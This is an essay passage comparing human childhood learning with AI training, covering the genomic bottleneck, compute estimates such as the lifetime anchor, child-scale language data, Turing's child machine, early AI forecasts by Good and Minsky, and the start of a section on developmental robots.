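A newborn therefore has a working brain but knows very little about its particular world. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes the inborn part as scaffolding. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active when the animal is in a certain spot. These cells start to form a map the first time a rat pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but the pup has to learn each map. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces on first seeing them, but they still have to learn who is who. Zador suggests that children learn language similarly, with inborn circuits that make it easy to pick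 up the words and grammar of whichever language they hear.

Many animals also inherit skills they don't have to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. An animal that is competent at birth is more likely to survive its first month and can breed sooner. Zador argues that a slow learner can compete only if learning eventually makes it better than an animal relying on instinct, for example because its surroundings change faster than instincts can evolve.

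### The genomic bottleneck

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, arranged in much the same way in every worm of an inbred strain. Its genome is easily large enough to list them all. The human genome is too small to list all the connections in a human brain, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

His calculation counts more than one bit per connection, because it includes the information needed to specify where each connection goes. Identifying one of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, so 10<sup>14</sup> connections require 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which is too few by a factor of roughly 600,000, even if all of it described the brain.

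Rules for growing connections take up much less room than a list of every connection, and simple rules can produce very large networks. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. It is less obvious that short rules could also pass on a skill.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial networks. The researchers trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Each neuron had a binary label, which stood in for the molecules on a real cell's surface. A second network, the "genome", had only about 2,000 weights. It received the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used the small network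 to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle.

A large network rebuilt from this genome read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training. When the genome was more than 1,000 times smaller than the network, accuracy was still 79%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A skill can therefore be passed on in a highly compressed form.

Passing through the bottleneck did not make the networks learn faster, however. In a harder test with colour photographs, the rebuilt network started at 76% and then improved at the same rate as an untrained network that had reached the same score. When Shuvaev and colleagues gave the digit-reading network pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network. They got some useful transfer between harder tasks when they rebuilt only the first layers, which detect general features of images. The experiment supports Zador's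 explanation of instinct better than it explains why children learn so quickly.

The bottleneck does limit how complicated the inborn part of a human mind can be. The whole genome, including the instructions for the rest of the body, would be a small file on a modern computer. A program of modest size could therefore be enough to start a mind, as in the old speculation about a simple seed program. But somebody would have to find the right program, and a genome also needs a cell and a womb to turn it into a brain.

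### Why childhood lasts so long

A growing brain needs a lot of energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combines existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain uses the equivalent of 53% of the body's resting energy in boys and 60% in girls. The figure peaks in childhood at about 66%. The body grows most slowly at the ages when the brain uses the most energy, and growth speeds up as the brain's demand falls.

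Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) reports that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's, and that the brain's energy needs conflict most with body growth at about age four. Kuzawa attributes this peak to the number of synapses, which he says is highest at that age. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* puts the highest synapse density earlier, at two to three years, so that part of the explanation is less certain than the energy figures.

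The scans show that the body grows more slowly when the brain uses more energy, which fits the old idea that children grow slowly to free up energy for their brains. They do not show that the brain itself needs twenty years to develop. It reaches adult size at around six. A machine would not have to divide its energy between a brain and a growing body, and its owners can give it as much electricity as they can pay for.

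The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks childhood is long because exploring and getting things done interfere with each other. Someone choosing between a favourite restaurant and an unknown one can have a reliably good meal or learn something new, but usually not both. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020), she argues that evolution separates the two activities in time, so that children explore while adults feed and protect them, and use what they learned once they grow up. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while people in foraging societies don't until they are at least 15.

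Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method named after the process of heating metal and cooling it slowly. The program begins with large random jumps between possible solutions, including bad ones, and gradually makes smaller, more careful changes. If it were careful from the start, it could get stuck on a solution that is better than anything nearby but much worse than one further away. On this view, a four-year-old's short attention span and impulsiveness help the child learn more about the world.

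Among birds, other mammals and even butterflies, too, species or individuals that depend more on learning tend to take longer to mature. But this is a correlation, and Gopnik mentions other possible causes. Large brains may take longer to grow, or a longer lifespan may have lengthened every stage of life, with a larger brain as a side effect.

Different abilities also seem to have their own periods of exploration, which would help explain why humans take two decades to mature. *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (Gopnik, 2019) reports that children become less flexible about physical problems, such as how a machine works, at around school age and again in adolescence. Their flexibility about social problems peaks in adolescence.

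Exploration is a better reason than energy to expect a long machine childhood, because a program, like a child, has to find out what works. But it might not need one long life to do so. Gopnik mentions that honeybee scouts explore while other workers collect food. Copies of a program could divide the work in the same way and share their results much more fully than bees can.

Cusack and colleagues focus mainly on the first year or so of life. In AI, a "foundation model" is a large network that first learns general patterns from a huge amount of unlabelled data and can then learn many specific tasks with little extra training. Language models, the best-known kind, learn from text by self-supervision, which means the correct answers used in training come from the data itself.

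Babies younger than about eight months know hardly any words, so nobody can teach them much by naming things, and they can't move well enough to learn much by trial and error. But they can watch and listen, and Cusack and colleagues propose that they spend this period learning general patterns that they can later use to learn to walk and talk. The researchers compare this to training simulated robots. A network trained only to walk usually needs complete retraining before it can run, while one first trained on observations of movement, without acting, can adapt to several tasks.

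The proposal is still a hypothesis. Cusack and colleagues predict that extra brain systems, perhaps in the frontal and temporal lobes, become involved once the helpless period ends. They say the idea can be tested by comparing artificial networks with infants' brains. They also acknowledge that macaques have a shorter helpless period but seem to represent what they see in much the same way, so a long period of watching may not be necessary for vision.

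### The lifetime anchor

If a childhood is a kind of training run, one can estimate how much computation it takes. This is the lifetime anchor, one of the reference points in Cotra's forecast. Cotra assumes that a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10<sup>15</sup> operations a second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Stopping at age twenty would lower the total only to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The brain's speed is much less certain than the length of childhood. After consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods of estimating it, Open Philanthropy concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance. Reasonable estimates range from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, which would put a childhood between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>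 FLOP.

The database *Compute-intensive models* lists the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 21 childhoods. It lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or more than 400 childhoods. The Grok-3 figure exceeds even the highest estimate for a childhood.

GPT-4 did not have an adult's full range of abilities, so a childhood's worth of computation is clearly not enough with the methods used to train it. But the human brain shows that some learning method can produce an adult mind with about that much, if the estimate of the brain's speed is right and the learner starts with what a baby inherits. The brain is a very good learner, so the anchor is of little use for estimating how much computation a worse one needs.

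Cotra thought that if the lifetime anchor was the right starting point, current methods would probably need about 1,000 times more computation than the anchor implied, or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. One of her reasons was that artificial systems already needed far more experience than people. By her count, the language model GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 for 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar practiced the strategy game StarCraft II for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with inherited expectations, for example about faces and physical objects, that a network may have to learn.

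She also drew on a comparison between human technology and nature. Manufacturing an artificial version of something biological tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources as nature's process, while running it takes only 10 to 1,000 times as many, and training is more like manufacturing than running.

Cotra doubted that the lifetime anchor was the right one. AlphaStar's training used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2019, and she thought that if 10 to 1,000 times as much were enough for a transformative AI, some rich company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out some of the lowest figures, which left a median of about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for this anchor, and gave it a weight of only 5%, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run for which the database gives a figure, Grok-3's, used less than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 therefore disproves the simplest version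 of the lifetime anchor, in which existing methods are as efficient as a child, but not Cotra's corrected version.

Zador gives another reason to be careful with the comparison. Training an artificial network from random weights has to replace both evolution and childhood, because the network inherits almost nothing. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, 21 childhoods is very little computation compared with the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP of the evolution anchor, though for a language model, text written by people makes up part of the difference.

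### A hundred million words

Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby hears about a million words a month. Other estimates are lower, at two to seven million a year, and by those a child has probably heard at most around 100 million words by adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child heard. A person who heard seven million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

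| Learner | Amount of language | Multiple of a child's 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Child entering adolescence | About 100 million words | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | About 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | More than 15 trillion tokens | About 110,000 |

Inherited knowledge can explain only part of this gap. Fifteen trillion tokens fill something like 60 terabytes, about 80,000 times the size of the human genome, so children can't have inherited anything resembling the missing text, though they may have inherited a much better way to learn. They also learn by seeing, touching and doing things, and by asking questions. Zador notes that although very few of the images a child sees come with labels, the total amount of sensory information is very large.

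Researchers have tried to find out how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. In 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or ten million in a smaller category. The organisers supplied texts that included transcribed speech, children's books and subtitles. They tested the models partly on grammar, for example by checking which of two nearly identical sentences a model gave a higher probability.

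The best entries in the first year did better on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave their models simple texts before difficult ones, as schools do, but this mostly didn't help. The winning model in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. No entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models, and scores depended strongly on how much computation the teams used.

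For the 2025 round, the organisers limited this advantage by allowing at most ten passes through the text. They also added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger teacher model. New architectures and training exercises tended to do best, and more computation no longer reliably meant a better score. The 2026 competition added a multilingual category.

These results show that a network without built-in grammar can learn a lot of grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. That weakens the argument that children need inborn grammar to do the same. But a model that judges sentences well is still far less capable than a twelve-year-old, who can also cook an egg and tell when a friend is upset. Even ten passes through the training text is generous, since children rarely hear the same sentence ten times word for word.

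Another way to give a network a child's experience is to put a camera on a child's head. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, from 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a child aged six to 25 months, only about 1% of the child's waking hours. They trained a network to match the images with what people were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

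The network started with no knowledge of objects or words, so ordinary life contains enough information to link many words to the things they describe. People had transcribed the speech, so unlike a child, the network didn't have to work out where one word ended and the next began. But it couldn't choose where to look, as a child can.

Networks can learn to process images from this kind of video without any words. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* notes that some self-supervised networks trained on recordings from children's cameras predict activity in the brain's visual areas at least as well as networks trained on labelled pictures.

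### Does a machine childhood have to take twenty years?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave one of the clearest arguments that a machine would need a long childhood in his 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. In it, a company sells digital creatures that learn from experience, and a few owners spend years raising them. One owner concludes that the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

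Data is incompressible if no description of it is shorter than the data itself. For example, the only way to pass on a string of random digits is to pass on every digit. If common sense is also incompressible, no programmer can replace a childhood with a short list of rules. This is plausible, because many attempts to write common sense down by hand have failed.

But incompressible data can still be read quickly. A film played at ten times its normal speed takes a tenth of the time and still includes every frame. Chiang's argument limits how much experience a machine can skip, but it doesn't determine how long the experience must take for an outside observer.

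Even if the first machine mind took twenty years to mature, later ones could be copied from it. Every child has to start again because parents can't copy their brains, but a trained network is a file. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and can be copied over a fast connection in minutes. Language models have also skipped some of the first childhood by learning from what people wrote about their own. Writing leaves out much of what a child learns by handling things, but it conveys enough that calling childhood "incompressible" seems too strong.

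The better argument for a long childhood is that nobody can speed up feedback from the real world. A gardener, for example, has to wait weeks to see whether a plant was watered correctly. Cotra calls the time it takes to tell whether a change made a system better or worse the "effective horizon length". She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative AI, and named this as her biggest source of uncertainty. If a learner needed 200 lessons that each took a month and built on the one before, they would take more than 16 years, no matter how fast the learner could think.

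Parallel copies of an AI could water 1,000 plants in 1,000 different ways during the same month. Many skills consist mainly of separate lessons like these, but running a business or keeping a friendship probably doesn't, because what happens in the third year depends on the first two. Developers can try to replace slow lessons with simulations or records of past events. These work well when the records include what would have happened after a different choice, but records usually leave this out.

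At the other extreme, the forum post *AI self-improvement is possible* estimates that a fully parallel machine could repeat a human's mental development in five minutes to a day. Its reasoning is that a synapse takes about half a millisecond to pass on a signal, while a transistor can switch more than ten million times as fast. Finishing twenty years of development in five minutes would mean running about two million times faster than a person.

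This estimate doesn't work because it relies on the speed of a single transistor, which is a poor guide to the speed of an artificial mind. A computer needs many transistors and many steps to do the work of one neuron, and it spends much of its time moving data. The estimate also assumes that a suitable world can keep up with the mind. It is of little use for planning a machine's childhood, though it does show that physics allows a very short one.

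Byrnes's comparison between a training run and a childhood is a more useful way to think about the time. If people write a brain-like learning algorithm that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to mature, a single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which is the same 32 years as the person. With 1,000 chips it would take about 12 days, and with 100,000, less than three hours. These shorter times assume that the chips share the work perfectly and that training never has to wait for events in the real world.

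Large training runs take weeks or months. Grok-3's training used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips about 54 days if each ran at a constant 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Real chips would take longer because they spend much of their time below full speed. Meta reported that its cluster of about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times during 54 days of training Llama 3.1.

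Companies also have an economic reason not to train a model for many years. In *The Longest Training Run*, from 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated that a run longer than about 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. A company that began a twenty-year training run today would probably stop it after a year or two and start again with newer technology.

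A machine probably wouldn't need twenty calendar years to acquire knowledge that it can get from text, simulation or many separate attempts. But nobody has shown how to greatly shorten the time needed to learn skills that depend on a long series of real events.

### Most models stop learning when training ends

Adults learn more slowly than children in many ways. Gopnik describes the young brain as flexible but inefficient and the adult brain as the reverse. Still, adults keep learning while they work, and a forty-year-old accountant can retrain as a nurse.

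Most language models in use do not keep learning after release, because developers freeze their weights once training ends. During a conversation, a model can use new information that someone gives it, and agent code can save notes for later, but the weights stay the same. The model is like a person who can keep a diary but whose skills never change. Developers usually add new abilities by training the model again or replacing it.

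The main obstacle to learning on the job is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since the 1980s. A network stores many abilities in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage abilities it already has. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but takes longer as the number of old examples grows.

Research on this problem, called continual learning, has made some progress. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, from 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large set of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Teaching the model new facts by changing all its weights lowered its score on an older set of questions by 89%. Their method lowered it by 11% and taught the new facts equally well.

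Skills are harder to add than facts, because a skill affects much more of what a model does. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model several skills in sequence without it losing the earlier ones. They gave the model an example of how to do a task, had it produce its own answer, and then trained it to answer that way without the example. Because the training material came from the model itself, it stayed close to what the model already did, and the training disrupted less of its existing behavior.

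Three or four skills are far fewer than a person learns between twenty and sixty. In both experiments, people also chose what the model learned and when, while a child, or an accountant who wants to become a nurse, can decide that for themselves.

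## Turing's child machine and the first estimates of how long it would take to teach

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper about whether machines can think, Turing (1950) proposed giving a machine a childhood. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In the last section, he considered how to write such a program.

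### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing first estimated how much storage the program would need. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He preferred the lower values and thought that most of the space held visual memories, so he would be surprised if a program needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits to play the imitation game. That is 125 megabytes, or half the size he gave for the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer on which he ran his own programs.

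He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years would therefore produce

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1.095 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits

This total is almost exactly the size Turing had in mind, though it drops to 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> with 250 working days a year. His estimate also assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", which is unrealistic for sixty programmers. They would also have to know what to write, and nobody could have given them a full description of an adult mind to copy. Turing wanted a quicker method than writing the whole program by hand.

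### A child program and its education

Turing wrote that an adult's mind is the result of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He proposed that people program only the state at birth and then teach the machine the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program easily.

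As a first approximation, Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not convert this into years. The components of his computers worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the extra speed as a safety margin and did not assume it would shorten the schooling.

Turing did not expect the first child program to be a good one. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this procedure to evolution:

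| Evolution | Building a child machine |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutation | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter |

Turing had two reasons to think the experimenter would be faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure whether a change is an advantage, and an intelligent observer can often tell sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Michie did this when he corrected the learning rule of his noughts-and-crosses program.

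Turing did not discuss how long each trial would last. If every machine needed twenty years of teaching before anyone could judge its design, an experimenter could finish only two trials in fifty years. The method is practical only if people can judge a design from a machine's early progress or teach many machines at once.

Turing answered the objection that a computer's rules cannot change because they determine everything it does. He replied that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and compared this to the United States Constitution, which stays in place while ordinary laws change. In his scheme, the experimenter would change the learning rule itself.

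He also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and recommended that the search be partly random. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try the numbers in order, or pick them at random and avoid having to record those already tried. The orderly method is faster in this case, because the only answer is 81, which someone starting at 51 reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. But Turing argued that a teacher would probably accept a great many different behaviours, so a random search would soon find one, while an orderly search might start in a long stretch that contained none.

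### Why rewards and punishments are too slow

Turing thought that a simple child machine could learn from rewards and punishments, as Michie's matchboxes later did. But he saw that these could be only part of its education, because each one gives the pupil very little information.

Turing's example was a child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to learn by heart, through a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and picking one letter out of 26 takes log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7 bits. For a poem of 1,000 letters, a child who did not know which letters were likely would need around 4,700 answers, about half of them blows. A teacher could give the child the same information in a few minutes by reading the poem aloud.

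Turing therefore also wanted the machine to have "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train it to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then teach it mostly in that language. In one version, the machine would have a built-in system of logic. If the teacher told it to do its homework, and it had already accepted that everything the teacher said was true, it would add the order to its established facts and start the homework.

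Language models also get most of their information from text and little from rewards, since a long answer may earn only a single score. But they learn language from text before the rewards begin, whereas Turing's pupil first needed rewards to learn the language of instruction.

Turing had already tried to teach a machine by reward and punishment alone. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes the design, which Turing called a P-type. The machine started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of code, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer in the 1940s, so he used a "paper machine", a person who followed the program's rules with pencil and paper. He found the results disappointing and reported that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching". His method included leaving the pain signal on while the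 machine ran, which he admitted was not much like how people teach children.

Turing hoped that computers would eventually take over the teaching. Programmers would put "teaching policies" into the computer along with the pupil, leave the system running, and interrupt it after a while to check its progress, like an "inspector of schools". This is close to how developers now use reinforcement learning, where a program gives the rewards and people check the results from time to time.

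### Ideas in a critical pile

The mathematician Ada Lovelace objected in the nineteenth century that a machine can do only what people tell it to. Turing compared such a machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below critical size. A neutron that enters the pile causes a small disturbance, which dies away. In a large enough pile, each neutron releases more than one other on average, and the disturbance keeps growing.

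Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them leads to less than one new idea on average. He thought a few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. Small differences near the threshold have large effects. If each idea leads to 0.9 others on average, a single idea starts a chain that dies out after an average of ten ideas, including the first. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 ideas on average, and the chain keeps growing.

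Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but he had no evidence that one could. He described this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim they were convincing arguments. His comparison of ideas to neutrons also leaves out quality. Neutrons are interchangeable, but a mind that keeps producing ideas has to reject most of them, so it needs a reliable way to tell which are good.

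In another remark that Proudfoot collects, Turing hoped for "a sort of snowball effect", in which each thing the machine learned would make the next easier to learn. This claim is more modest than the critical pile analogy, and it describes what happens to many children when they learn to read.

### Good's lizard, baby and genius

During the Second World War, Turing worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, with the statistician I. J. Good and with Michie, who later built the matchbox machine. According to Proudfoot, Michie remembered the three of them as a sort of discussion club on the idea of a child machine. Good later estimated when such a machine might be built and how much it would cost.

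In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard, an animal held back by its small brain. He reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though the baby's ancestors had been human for only about a million of them. Good thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much but probably be possible. For a small percentage more, engineers could build the equivalent of the baby Isaac Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it itself worked and ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine. At that point, Good expected an "explosive" development in science.

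He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reads Good's cost estimate as 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based it on roughly 10 billion neurons in the human cortex, which works out to five cents a neuron.

Good's lizard argument counts only the million years in human form, so it leaves out most of the time since the human line separated from the line that led to lizards and birds. That split happened about 300 million years ago, roughly halfway through the history of nervous systems. If time measures difficulty, getting from that common ancestor to a human baby was about as hard as getting from the first nerves to that ancestor, and Good's count makes the later steps look much easier. Time is also a poor measure of difficulty, because natural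 selection was mostly acting on traits other than intelligence.

Good considered it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling, but he allowed that he might be wrong. In that case, people would have to be content with machines that were extremely useful for finding information and could translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration.

Three years later, Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Critics said that building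 a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless because making people is easier. Good replied that for double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support the doubling, although the explosion depends on the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence being cheap.

Good's machine would contain a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once. If engineers chose the network's parameters well and connected it properly to the machine's senses and movements, it would learn from experience through rewards and punishments, much as a child does. The machine would need to use ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good thought the education would be easier if the machine was partly a robot, because a robot's actions are concrete.

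Good's proposed learning rule resembles Michie's beads. Each artificial synapse would have a limited set of possible strengths. It might move up one step after a successful use, or down one after a long period without use. Good kept the probability of each move small so that the strengths would not change too quickly.

Good did not estimate how long the education would take, but he said that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. An instructor who gave the machine one statement every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost five years to get through ten million. That is shorter than a childhood, but the lessons would have had to start by 1973 for Good's machine to be ready in 1978.

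### Genius within months

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers, and many thought it optimistic. "Give us 15 years" was a common answer, but by his account all agreed that such a machine would come.

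Minsky disputed the quotation. Muehlhauser found accounts of this in two histories of AI. One reports that Minsky vehemently denied making the statement when he saw it in print, and the other that he wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser did not have. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Other problems with the article also give reason to doubt the quotation. The article misspells the name of the robot Shakey and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen, because the team was changing computers during his visit.

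The estimate of three to eight years is therefore weak evidence of what Minsky believed. His idea that a machine could take over its own improvement is better documented. In a 1966 passage that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that a program with a model of its own workings could apply its problem-solving ability to improving itself. He said existing programs were not clever enough to do this and could improve only much simpler programs, but once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

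Minsky was also optimistic in his own writing. In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later said he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using this line is from 1981. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

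| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Computers that play the imitation game well by about 2000 |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines in 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century |
| Minsky | 1967 | Problem "substantially solved" within a generation |
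| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | Average human intelligence between 1973 and 1978, genius months later |
| Other researchers in *Life* | 1970 | About 15 years |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take 10 years |

In 1959 Good put his target 20 years away, and in 1970 he put it 24 years away. The wider field was more cautious. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

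### What the early forecasters got wrong

The biggest mistake in the early estimates was underestimating how much computing power was needed. Turing thought that programming was the main problem and that computers were probably fast enough already. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said he doubted that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he considered it possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

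Turing's comparison with nerve cells does not account for how many of them work at the same time. A single processor 1,000 times as fast as a neuron, doing the work of 10 billion neurons one after another, would run 10 million times slower than the brain, and a twenty-year childhood would take 200 million years. A mind may not need every neuron, and Turing thought that higher thinking used only a small part of the brain, but a thousandfold advantage in speed is tiny compared with this gap. Good understood the problem better, so he wanted a machine with a vast number of parts working in parallel.

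By 1963, the mathematician Claude Shannon had written that even if engineers had 10 billion neurons, they would not know how to connect them. The simulated networks of the time had a few thousand at best. He expected nothing spectacular from that line of research for a decade or two. Careful forecasts like this attracted less attention than less careful ones.

Many early researchers also believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and that a program which mastered it would therefore have most of what it needed for everything else. Turing was less sure, and recommended trying both chess and spoken English as places to start.

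Turing hoped that a child's mind would be easy to program, and he was partly right. The human genome is only about six times as large as his estimate for the whole program, so the inborn part of a mind can be compact, but it has not been easy to find. A newborn's brain also has more structure than the blank notebook he compared it to.

Proudfoot notes that AI researchers largely ignored Turing's proposal for a child program for many years, and that Michie criticised them for this when the field turned to expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge. People wrote these systems by hand, as Turing's sixty programmers would have done, but on a smaller scale. Expert systems could be profitable, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. However, they did not develop into anything broader.

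Large neural networks learned a wide range of skills, but they needed far more language than a child hears. Turing's assumption that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child therefore did not hold for them. Their training still took only months, partly because no teacher had to prepare the lessons or read them aloud.

Other parts of the early proposals have held up well. Good expected people to train the machine first by demonstration and then by conversation, with rewards in both stages. Developers of language models also start with examples and add rewards later. Turing predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil, as people who train neural networks are today. He also expected a machine that had learned its skills to make mistakes in a natural way, since learned behaviour is never completely certain. The explosion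 that Good and Minsky described remains a forecast, although AI companies have started using their models for some of their research.

Turing was wrong about which subjects would be difficult for a machine. In the 1940s, he expected a "brain" without a body to do well at chess and codebreaking but to struggle with human languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on the senses and movement. Language models later learned to write fluently from text alone. He thought the surest way to build a thinking machine was to give it cameras, microphones and wheels and let it "roam the countryside", learning for itself. He gave up the plan as too slow and impractical, and roboticists did not seriously return to it until the 1990s.

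## Robots built to learn like infants

The roboticists who took up Turing's plan built machines that learned to follow corridors, obey spoken commands and play with toys, often within minutes or hours. None of the machines came close to an adult's range of skills.

### A program that names no task

In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, an article in *Science* from January 2001, Weng, McClelland and colleagues proposed a general method for building such robots. The seven authors came from computer science, psychology, neuroscience and speech research. Their method has four steps:

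1. Design a body for the conditions in which the robot will work, such as on land or under water.
2. Write a "developmental program", which determines how the robot learns but is not specific to any task.
3. Switch the robot on, which they call its "birth".
4. Raise the robot by interacting with it in real time, from "infancy" to "adulthood".

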